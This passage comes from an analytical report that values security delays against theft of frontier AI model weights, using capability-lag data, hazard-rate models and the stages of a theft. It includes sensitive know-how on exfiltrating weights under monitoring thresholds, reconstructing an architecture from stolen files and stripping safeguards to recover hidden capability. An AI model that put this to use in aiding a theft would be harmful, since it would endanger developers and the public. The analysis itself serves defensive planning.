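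### What pretraining loss adds

OpenAI's pretraining losses seem to show a much sharper break. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published results for 13 base models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper for METR, fits two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

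It would be wrong to multiply the pace by seven. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Pretraining loss does not capture that stage, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

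The break in the loss does not appear in the ECI or METR's own capability index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR hypothesizes that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

gw offers a simpler explanation for the break itself. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would make the recent fall partly a matter of catching up, and the rate would not last. For valuing a delay, the loss record is best treated as a reason to test a higher pace than the ECI alone would suggest. There is no reliable way to convert it into points.

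### Models exist before their release dates

Nearly all the dates above are release dates, but a thief can steal a model as soon as its weights exist. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. OpenAI may have kept training the model in between, but some version of the weights must have existed by December. Epoch's earlier table also includes test results for pre-release versions of GPT-5.5.

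The wait between a model's completion and its release varies, so using release dates can distort estimates of spacing, step size and pace. If every model waited equally long, all the dates would shift by the same amount and these estimates would not change. In the September table, the pace from o3's release to GPT-5's was 0.8 points a month. Dating o3 from its announcement while keeping GPT-5's release date would halve that. A fair comparison would use both models' completion dates, which only OpenAI knows.

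Counting time from a model's release instead of its completion causes a larger error in the value of a delay. Suppose the developer in the base case completes a model three months before releasing it. A thief who takes the weights on the day of release has in effect been delayed by three months, and gains 5.6 point-months instead of the 22.5 available at completion. An analyst who considered only thefts after release would miss three quarters of the possible loss, and a security measure that took effect at release would be too late to prevent that part.

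Even the completion date is somewhat arbitrary. Developers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, during training, and a thief could take one of those. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, concluded from METR's chart of Anthropic's models that some of the unreleased ones were probably checkpoints of models that Anthropic later released or had already released. They differed from the public versions by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, so a thief who took an early checkpoint would lose little capability.

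Public scores can also understate what the weights can do. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as a model of the same class as its restricted Mythos models, made safe for general use. When its safeguards flagged a question, Fable 5 refused to answer or passed the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index. A thief who removed the safeguards might therefore have a better model than the public score suggests. Independent testers could not measure Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. A developer estimating its own step sizes should use internal tests run without safeguards.

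## Estimating what the thief would have without stealing

The capability gap depends on the thief's baseline as well as the pace of progress. With the other base-case inputs unchanged, an immediate theft is worth more than five times as much with a baseline lag of eight months as with a lag of four. Published measurements of the lag cover that whole range.

### Four alternatives to theft

A state that wants a capable model can train one, download an open-weight one, distil a rival's model or pay for access to one. Its baseline at any moment is the best model these options give it, so even a state with no AI industry can have a good baseline if someone else publishes a strong model.

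The baseline depends on who the thief is. A Chinese intelligence agency could presumably use the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones, as well as anything it could download. A state without a leading developer has only open-weight models and whatever access it can buy. The difference between these baselines has been small so far because, according to Epoch AI, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China.

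Paid access is the hardest alternative to score because its value depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. A customer can already use a frontier model for anything the provider permits. Stealing the weights would also let the thief remove the safeguards, work unobserved and keep using the model after the provider closes the account. Paid access may be nearly as good as theft for an agency that wants help with ordinary programming, but of almost no use to one that wants to attack power grids.

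Companies can sell access only to models they have released, which limits this alternative further. Suppose the developer in the base case completes a model three months before releasing it. If paid access were a perfect substitute from the release date, the thief's advantage would end in month 3 instead of month 7, and an immediate theft would be worth 12.5 point-months instead of 22.5. A three-month delay would remove all of that value, since the thief would not have a usable copy until month 4. If paid access were no substitute, the original figures would still apply.

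### Measured lags

Most of the published measurements come from three organisations. Epoch AI compares scores on its capabilities index and, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, on its separate cyber index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models, including the one in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills and published its first estimate of the lag in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

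| Measured by | Models behind the frontier | Period or release date | Skills | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese | 2023 to December 2025 | General | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | General | 8 |
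| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI | Open-weight | January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | April and June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Published October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM models are Chinese and open-weight, so the lower rows apply to a Chinese agency and to a thief elsewhere. CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 are the time since the release of the American models that CAISI found comparable.

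For each date, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and measures the time since the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within 1 point of each other as equal. The 14-month maximum lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. A Chinese agency could also download open-weight models from other countries, so its baseline may have been better than the seven-month average suggests.

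The method for open-weight models is similar but more lenient. Epoch re-estimated its index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher would lengthen the lag from four months to six and raise the value of an immediate theft from 5.6 to 15.6 point-months. The six-month lag is better for valuing a theft, because a model with only a small chance of being as good as the stolen one is a poor substitute for it.

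### Longer lags on private tests

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was roughly level with models released two months earlier. CAISI tested it on a suite that included non-public benchmarks and found it comparable to GPT-5, which was eight months old. In software engineering, V4 Pro scored 5 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, and 16 points lower on PortBench, a private one that CAISI built.

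GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

One plausible explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for public benchmarks, which Epoch AI gives as a reason its own four-month figure may be too short. Epoch also notes that leading American companies sometimes hold back their best models, and the comparison omits models that outsiders cannot test.

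A thief wants a model that can solve new problems, so the private tests are the better guide. The choice of tests matters because an immediate theft is worth 49 times as much with an eight-month lag as with a two-month one. However, AISI believes that it slightly underestimated the open models, which would make the lag look longer than it is. It made no special effort to get the best out of them, and a state that relied on them presumably would.

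### Lags in different skills

In July 2026, how far China trailed America in AI depended on the task. American leaders had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). But it was still 5 points behind Fable 5 on Epoch's general index, and much further behind in hacking.

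AISI measured hacking skills in two ways. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded novice and others requiring deep expertise. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

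AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. But an intelligence agency would presumably want a model that could carry out a whole attack, so the longer lag may be more relevant to a theft.

Both results compare GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its figures did not show whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives an early indication. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

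The same assessment included 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. The leading American models achieved it in 20 of the tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. That difference would be hard to predict from a 5-point gap on the general index. For a thief who wants this one ability, the relevant lag is the time until any alternative has it.

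### When months and points disagree

Epoch AI's two figures for open-weight models in early 2026, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), look inconsistent. Epoch compared the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI took 8.5 months to get from the first to the second.

The lag depends partly on where the count begins. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Counting from the release of GPT-5, the model it had overtaken, Kimi K2.6 was 8.4 months behind. Epoch counts from the last day when no frontier model scored higher than Kimi K2.6, which was the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025. That gives a lag of only about five months. The lenient statistical test shortens it further, because the scores are uncertain enough that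 Kimi K2.6 might also have matched some later models.

The gap in points can also change while the lag in months barely changes. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap widened from about 6 points to almost 8, but the lag grew by only three days.

The longer count is right for a thief who took GPT-5 when it came out. Open-weight models took about eight months to match GPT-5, which agrees with CAISI's finding for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows how much the choice of count matters if the thief starts 8 points behind the stolen model, closes the gap at a steady rate and needs one month to put the copy to use.

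| Time to close an 8-point gap (months) | Gain from immediate theft (point-months) | Removed by a three-month delay | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 100% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 84% |
| 8.5 | 26.5 | 16.9 | 64% |

Comparing point gaps published at different dates can also mislead. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the open-weight gap at about 7 points and compared it to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In Epoch's later tables, the gap between o3 and GPT-5 is about 3 points. A change from 7 points to 8 therefore doesn't show that open models fell further behind.

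News reports often use percentages instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. These percentages cannot be used in the calculation because they depend on where the scale starts. An 8-point gap is 5% of a score of 159. If Epoch had fixed its two anchor models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same gap would be 14% of a score of 59.

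### Adding up the routes to a substitute

A measured lag combines the results of every route the thief's side has used, but Commey models the routes separately. Commey's model is meant for decisions about open release, so it also includes what defenders would gain from access. The part useful for valuing a delay is the adversary's wait for an *adequate substitute*, meaning an AI model good enough for the task in question.

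Each route has a rate, λ, which is its chance of success per unit of time. A route with a rate of 0.5 a year would take two years on average if it were the only one. The probability that it has still not succeeded after t years is e^(−λt). If the routes are independent, the probability that none has succeeded is the product of these terms, so the rates add:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …, and the expected wait is 1/λ

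Suppose that theft has a rate of 0.5 a year and that two other routes, such as distillation and domestic development, have rates of 1 each. The total is 2.5 a year, so the expected wait is 0.4 years, or 4.8 months. If the developer made theft impossible, the total would fall to 2 a year and the expected wait would rise to 6 months. Preventing theft entirely would therefore add a delay of only 1.2 months, even though theft would take an average of two years if it were the only route.

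Commey also gives a formula for the adversary's discounted access, which is the expected number of years with a substitute after giving later years less weight:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Here ρ is the discount rate. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.35 a year, an adversary that had a substitute from the start would have 2.86 discounted years of access.

| Security measure | Theft rate (per year) | Total rate (per year) | Expected wait (months) | Discounted access (years) |
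|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 2.51 |
| Makes theft take twice as long | 0.25 | 2.25 | 5.3 | 2.47 |
| Prevents theft | 0 | 2 | 6.0 | 2.43 |

The value of weight security depends heavily on how good the thief's other options are. With other routes available, preventing theft reduces the thief's discounted access by only 3%. If theft were the only route, preventing it would reduce that access from 1.68 years to zero.

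These results assume that the routes are independent, and Commey acknowledges that adding the rates rules out common shocks. But a chip shortage would slow both domestic development and the training of distilled models. Suppose the two other routes are equally likely to be both fast, at 1.5 a year each, or both slow, at 0.5 each. Each route's average rate is still 1 a year, but preventing theft now lengthens the expected wait from 5.7 months to 8. This gain of 2.3 months is almost twice the earlier one, because theft shortens the wait most when the other routes are slow.

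Independence can also fail in the opposite direction. An agency that gave up on stealing weights might move its hackers and money to distillation, which would speed up that route and cancel some of the benefit.

A constant rate describes break-ins better than research. A break-in might succeed in the first week, but a laboratory seven months behind is very unlikely to catch up that soon. If the other routes were certain to deliver a substitute in month 7 and never earlier, theft at a rate of 0.5 a year would reduce the expected wait to 6.1 months. That average does not distinguish early thefts from late ones, but the triangle in the base case does, because an early theft gives the thief a larger and longer lead. Commey's model treats a substitute as either adequate or inadequate, which suits a single dangerous ability better than a gradual rise in capability.

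### Released and unreleased models

Banerjee's doubts about the value of stolen weights depend on open-weight models being only a couple of months behind, but most measured lags are longer. An immediate theft is worth nine times as much with a four-month lag, the shortest in the recent tests, as with a two-month lag. Banerjee's argument fits a thief who wants to sell the model or serve it to the public, and who would therefore have to compete with free models and the original developer. It fits less well if the thief wants an ability that open models lack.

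Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models, especially ones that speed up AI research. Part of this exception follows from the lag. For a thief that relies on open-weight models, the months between a model's completion and its release add to the lag behind the public frontier. This does not hold for a state that can use its own companies' unreleased models. If those companies wait equally long before releasing, the wait adds nothing to the state's lag.

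The other part of the exception is that the stolen model could speed up research, and even a speed-up far smaller than Banerjee's fivefold example would matter. Suppose the model speeds up progress on the thief's side by 20% for the six months in which it is better than anything else they have. In the base case, that adds 0.25 points a month, so by month 7 they would be 1.5 points further ahead than without the theft. If that gain lasted for a year, it would be worth 18 point-months, nearly as much as the 22.5 from using the stolen model directly.

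The 20% is an assumption, but METR's guess about Anthropic implies a larger effect at that company. If AI help accounts for 80% of the rise from 15 to 29 points a year, it has made Anthropic's progress about 60% faster. A thief with fewer chips and less practice would probably gain less. A three-month delay would halve the months of faster research, and so halve the lasting lead. The same delay removes 75% of the direct gain, so it is less effective against a thief who wants the model for research.

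### Counting distillation or past thefts twice

Measured lags already include the effects of distillation, such as the large-scale campaigns that US agencies alleged in September 2026. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in export controls. If so, the measured lag is shorter than it would be without them. An analyst who shortens that lag further to allow for distillation counts the same effect twice.

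The size of the effect is uncertain. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support US science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. A model that learned mainly by imitation might well do better on familiar tasks than on hard new ones, but tuning for public benchmarks could produce the same pattern.

The baseline should exclude anything the thief's side gained from weights stolen in the past, but include gains from stolen research methods. Benchmark scores don't show which gains came from stolen weights. If Chinese companies had benefited from an undetected theft of weights, the measured lag would be too short and the calculation would undervalue a delay.

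Policy can also change the baseline. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they tightened controls on chips and disrupted distillation. It cited an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A lead of that size has a precedent, since Chinese models were 14 months behind in the spring of 2024. But Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. In late November, Ahmed (2026) gave a lower figure of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

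| Baseline lag (months) | Gain from immediate theft (point-months) | Removed by a three-month delay | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (base case) | 22.5 | 16.9 | 75% |
| 9 | 40.0 | 24.4 | 61% |
| 12 | 75.6 | 35.6 | 47% |
| 24 | 330.6 | 80.6 | 24% |

A policy that weakens the thief's alternatives therefore makes weight security more valuable. At a lag of 12 months, the same three-month delay is worth about twice as much as in the base case. The thief would also have more reason to steal. In Commey's model, an adversary that values access more puts more effort into getting it and so succeeds sooner.

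## Estimating how long the thief needs to obtain a model and put it to use

The base case assumes the thief needs one month to put a copy to use. Each month spent on this reduces the thief's gain as much as a month of delay in getting the copy. A thief gains 10 point-months whether they wait two months for a copy and put it to use in one, or get it at once and take three months to put it to use.

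Five stages lie between a finished model and a thief who benefits from it.

| Stage | What the thief has to do | Who mainly sets its length | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Reach the machines that hold the weights | Developer | Delay (D) |
| Copying | Move the file out of the data centre | Developer | Delay (D) |
| Getting the model to run | Match the weights with working software | Thief | Absorption time (a) |
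| Finding computing power | Free or buy enough chips | Thief | Absorption time (a) |
| Fitting it into real work | Connect the model to tools, data and staff | Thief | Absorption time (a) |

Security measures mostly lengthen the delay, but their value also depends on the absorption time. The table compares an immediate theft with one that takes three months. All other base-case inputs are the same.

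| Absorption time | Gain from immediate theft (point-months) | Removed by a three-month delay | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 28.5 | 19.7 | 69% |
| 1 month (base case) | 22.5 | 16.9 | 75% |
| 2 months | 15.6 | 13.1 | 84% |
| 4 months | 5.6 | 5.6 | 100% |

The same delay is worth three and a half times as much when the thief needs a week to obtain a model and put it to use as when the thief needs four months.

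### Gaining access

Most security standards list the protections a developer should have, which is hard to convert into months. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, includes time in its definition of security levels. It has five levels, one for each of RAND's five attacker categories. A developer reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by that category of attacker to steal its weights in under two months.

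The definition leaves open what happens after the second month. In the worst case that still passes the test, the thief has a 5% chance of succeeding immediately and otherwise succeeds as soon as the two months are up. Its expected gain is then

0.05 × 22.5 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.6 point-months

But the thief might have the same small chance of success every month. A 5% chance over two months then implies an average wait of 39 months, and the expected gain is only 1.1 point-months. Both developers have the same security level, although one loses almost ten times as much as the other. To value a delay, an analyst would also need to know the chance that the thief still hasn't succeeded after four months and after six.

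Two months is short compared with the operations that RAND describes, which last a year or more in the top two categories. But an agency can do much of that work before the model exists, by breaking into the company's network or recruiting an employee and then waiting. A thief already inside when the developer completes the model may need no time for this stage. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of the leading American companies could interact with model weights in their daily research, and any of them might provide such a head start.

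Raising the security level is also slow. Dean allows about 12 months for a top-priority government effort to take a company from the third level to the fifth. Of 27 participants at a November 2024 workshop, 15 thought the government could not secure an entire frontier project to the highest level in under six months, even if it made this its top defence priority with a budget above $100 billion. Six thought it could. A developer that produces a new generation every two months would complete six generations during a 12-month upgrade.

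### Copying the file

If the thief wants to stay hidden, the time needed for copying follows from two numbers:

copying time = file size ÷ outflow per month that can go unnoticed

Dean forecasts that in April 2027 a frontier model will take up 10 terabytes, and that a thief will need to copy 5 terabytes a month to finish in two months. That is a steady flow of about 15 megabits per second, which many home internet connections could carry. If better monitoring halved the amount a thief could copy unnoticed each month, copying would take four months. With instant access and the other inputs at their base-case values, the thief's gain would then fall from 10 point-months to 2.5.

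Smaller models need tighter limits on outgoing data to delay theft by the same amount of time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, according to Liu and Zhang (2026) in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*. Stored at one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a thief moving 5 terabytes a month would copy in 17 days. Extending that to two months would require limiting the unnoticed outflow to 1.4 terabytes a month. Compression can also greatly shorten the copying time.

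A thief who doesn't mind being discovered has no need to keep traffic low enough to go unnoticed, and can copy the file as fast as the connection allows. Monitoring helps against that thief only if someone can cut the connection before the copy is complete. A physical cap on the connection slows any thief, including one trying to stay hidden. According to Dean, restricting high-bandwidth links out of data centres is the main challenge in reaching the third level.

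### Getting the model to run

To run stolen weights, a thief needs software that applies them in the right order. In a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, someone asked whether a thief could reconstruct an unreleased model from its weights alone. One reply pointed out that the file lists the size of each block of numbers, and often its name, which may be enough to guess the layers. The thief would also need the activation function, a simple formula applied within each layer, but could test the few standard ones.

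Another respondent estimated that the work would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained. The respondent cited Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which took outsiders a fair amount of effort to get working properly, even though they had a faulty implementation and a paper describing the model.

These are informal guesses, and the upper one is probably not very relevant to a state. According to the same thread, a thief able to steal the weights could very likely steal at least part of the code too, which would make the architecture fairly easy to work out. The lower guess fits the base case reasonably well. If the job takes 30 person-months and can be split evenly among 30 engineers, they can finish it in a month.

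The developer can add to this time by keeping the code on separate machines with separate access rights. The thief must then either break in twice or reconstruct what is missing. An extra month the thief spends on this is worth the same to the developer as an extra month spent copying.

The thief may also need to adapt the model to different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) names Google and Amazon as the main sources of Anthropic's computing power. Both companies design their own AI chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found essentially none of these in China. A stolen Anthropic model might therefore come with code that no Chinese data centre could run unchanged.

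Chinese companies have practice with this kind of conversion. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's models use an 8-bit number format that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip doesn't support, so DeepSeek converts them to another 8-bit format. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it had already optimised the model for Huawei's chips. The delivery company Meituan reported training a model of 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, which is considerably harder than running a finished model.

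AI coding agents should shorten the work further. They are well suited to porting because they can check the new program against the existing one. The thief may have no reference answers for an unreleased model, but serious mistakes would still produce garbled text or poor test scores. Once a single slow copy works, the thief can also use the stolen model to help write the faster version. A few weeks seems a reasonable estimate for this stage for a well-staffed agency that has taken the code, though nobody has published a measurement.

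### Finding enough computing power

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that high running costs would make stolen weights less valuable. He considers a future in which the scale of training stops growing at about GPT-4's level and models improve by using more computation for each answer. A thief would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for every answer. If each answer took 100 times as much computation, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks.

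The size of this effect depends on how much the thief uses the model. By Ord's rough figures, a GPT-4-level model is trained on 10 trillion tokens and produces about 1,000 tokens per answer. It would have to give 10 billion answers before running it had used more computation than training it. With 100 times as many tokens per answer, the threshold falls to 100 million answers. A thief asking 1,000 questions a day would take about 270 years to reach that.

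AI agents have changed those numbers. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that a complex agent task can use several million tokens. At 3 million tokens a task, the threshold is 3.3 million tasks, which would take about nine years at 1,000 a day. In October 2026 Moonshot charged 13 yuan per million tokens read and 68 yuan per million written for Kimi K3.1 Pro, about a third less than for K3. A task that read 3 million tokens and wrote 100,000 would cost 46 yuan, or roughly $7. A stolen American model might cost several times more to run, but even at $70 a task, 1,000 tasks a day would cost about $26 million a year, a modest sum for an espionage operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

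Besides money, China is limited by US export controls, which restrict its supply of advanced chips. ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that China had access to computing power equal to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's total. A companion article, Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, reached almost the same number by starting from the needs of China's AI models. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at just over 5% of the world total, because it leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

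An intelligence service would presumably avoid running stolen weights in a foreign company's data centre. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's figure falls to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. How much of that a thief needs depends on the purpose:

| Use of the stolen model | Computing power needed (H100-equivalents) | Share of chips inside China |
|---|---|---|
| About a million agent tasks a day | 12,000 | 0.7% |
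| A public service on the scale of OpenAI's in 2025 | 850,000 | 47% |

The smaller figure is based on a fleet of 16,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly has. Cunningham estimates that such a fleet could realistically process at least 3.1 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, enough for a million tasks of 3 million tokens each. A stolen model that needed ten times as much computation per token could still complete 100,000 tasks a day. The larger figure is half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. OpenAI used roughly half of them to serve about a billion people.

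Ord's argument therefore applies to a thief who wants to offer the model to the public, but much less to an intelligence agency. His premise has also weakened, because OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than before and the gains from reinforcement learning are stored in the weights too. A thief gets the gains from both without paying for the training.

But the chips are already in heavy use. Liu and Zhang reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because requests were approaching its capacity. China's daily use of tokens almost quadrupled in the six months to June 2026, according to Huxiu. A state can take chips away from paying customers, and the first of these uses would require very few. This stage might add weeks for a Chinese agency. A state without a large stock of chips would first have to buy or rent them, which could take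 much longer.

### Using the model at small scale

A shortage of chips doesn't have to stop the thief from using the model. It might run the stolen copy for part of the intended work and its own models for the rest. If f is the fraction of the work that the copy does, the average gain at time t is

f × (C − B(t))

With f at 25%, an immediate theft in the base case yields 5.6 point-months instead of 22.5. A three-month delay removes 4.2 point-months instead of 16.9. The share removed is still 75%, because f reduces both figures by the same proportion.

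Perhaps more often, the thief would start small and expand. If it ran the copy at 25% of full scale for the first two months and at full scale afterwards, it would gain 3.1 point-months in months 1 to 3 and 10 in months 3 to 7. Full use starting at month 2.4 would yield the same total of 13.1, so an analyst could treat this thief as having an absorption time of 2.4 months. Delaying the whole sequence by three months would remove 11.3 point-months, or 86% of the total.

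The fraction probably exaggerates what the thief loses. A hacking team with limited computing power would save the stolen model for its hardest targets and use its own models for routine work. A thief who wants a single dangerous ability may need only one running copy. AI research is different because researchers also need chips for experiments. In 2025, OpenAI devoted about as much computing power to research and training as to serving users.

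### Fitting the model into real work

The length of the last stage varies most with the thief's purpose. The Cipher Brief expects China to use stolen models for military work, hacking and AI research, and notes that its military already uses American open-source models. An organisation that has built its tools around one model can often switch to a better one quickly. A hacking unit or laboratory that already uses AI agents might therefore need only days, but putting a model into a weapon would take longer.

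Military history contains examples of much slower absorption. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to match a rival's best weapon. One was Germany's attempt to copy the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which made every existing battleship obsolete when Britain commissioned it in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships and limited access to British technology, but it copied the design within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets' guns were about equally accurate.

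China had more trouble matching the F-22, an American stealth fighter. It began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers obtained about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth aircraft. That is five times the size of the largest model in Dean's forecast. But the J-20 did not enter service until 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and probably software.

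They give two reasons why copying has become harder. First, a modern weapon requires specialised factories, laboratories and staff, which they call *absorptive capacity*. The Soviet Union learned through spies how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Second, modern weapons depend on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to recreate a material for its own nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the experts had left.

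China has since made progress. The Aviationist (2025) reported what seemed to be the 300th J-20, and 19FortyFive's *Not So Mighty Dragon* cites an estimate of about 120 built a year, though their engines may last only a quarter as long as Western ones. Even so, if absorbing a stolen model took as long as copying a weapon, no delay would be worth paying for, because the thief's own models would overtake the stolen one long before it was ready. Germany's three years, the fastest time in the comparison, is five times the baseline lag of seven months.

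The comparison fails because the weights are a finished product rather than a blueprint for one, and they already contain the results of the staff's tacit knowledge. In Gady's *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli says that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out technical details and production procedures. A thief with the complete weights and the code doesn't need to produce the model. Mistakes are also much less serious. A tiny flaw in a jet engine can destroy the aircraft, but an engineer who misconfigures a model can fix the error and try again the same day.

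The history is a better guide to what the thief does next. Training a successor to the stolen model requires far more computing power, as well as tacit knowledge that the weights do not supply. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips in training, but only about three to five when running a model. Gilli and Gilli also expect that integrating AI into weapons will require large investments and long trial and error. An absorption time of one month is plausible for hacking or programming, but a thief who wants a better missile could easily need longer than the seven months that the stolen model stays ahead.

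### When stages overlap

When stages must happen one after another, their durations add up. If access takes half a month, copying one and a half months, and absorption one month, the thief starts using the model after three months. But the thief can do much of the absorption work before copying finishes, such as studying the stolen code, preparing software and setting chips aside.

A longer delay gives the thief more time for these preparations. If a measure raises the delay from 2 months to 5, and the thief uses the extra time to cut its absorption time from 1 month to half a month, the thief starts using the model after 5.5 months instead of 6. The measure therefore delays the theft by 3 months but the use of the model by only 2.5.

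The loss is larger when something else was already holding the thief up. Let P be the month in which the thief's preparations are complete, and r the months of work that can begin only when both the copy and the preparations are ready. Then

first day of effective use = the later of D and P, plus r

With r at 1 month, the same measure has very different effects:

| Preparations complete | First use with a delay of 2 months | First use with a delay of 5 months | Time bought | Gain removed (point-months) |
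|---|---|---|---|---|
| By month 2 | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months | 9.4 |
| Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months | 5.0 |
| Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | 1 month | 1.9 |
| Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 6 | None | 0 |

A thief whose chips won't be ready until month 5 loses nothing by waiting until then for the weights. The measure has its full value only against a thief who could use the weights immediately, most likely a state that already runs large models of its own. The developer can rarely observe the thief's preparations, so it would be prudent to assume that such a state has made them, and to treat the full three months as the longest delay the measure could cause.

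## Working out the value when each new model can be stolen too

The 75% loss from a three-month delay in the base case applies only if the thief still takes the same model. If the developer finishes a new generation every two months, a better model will exist by then, and a thief who can take that one instead loses much less.

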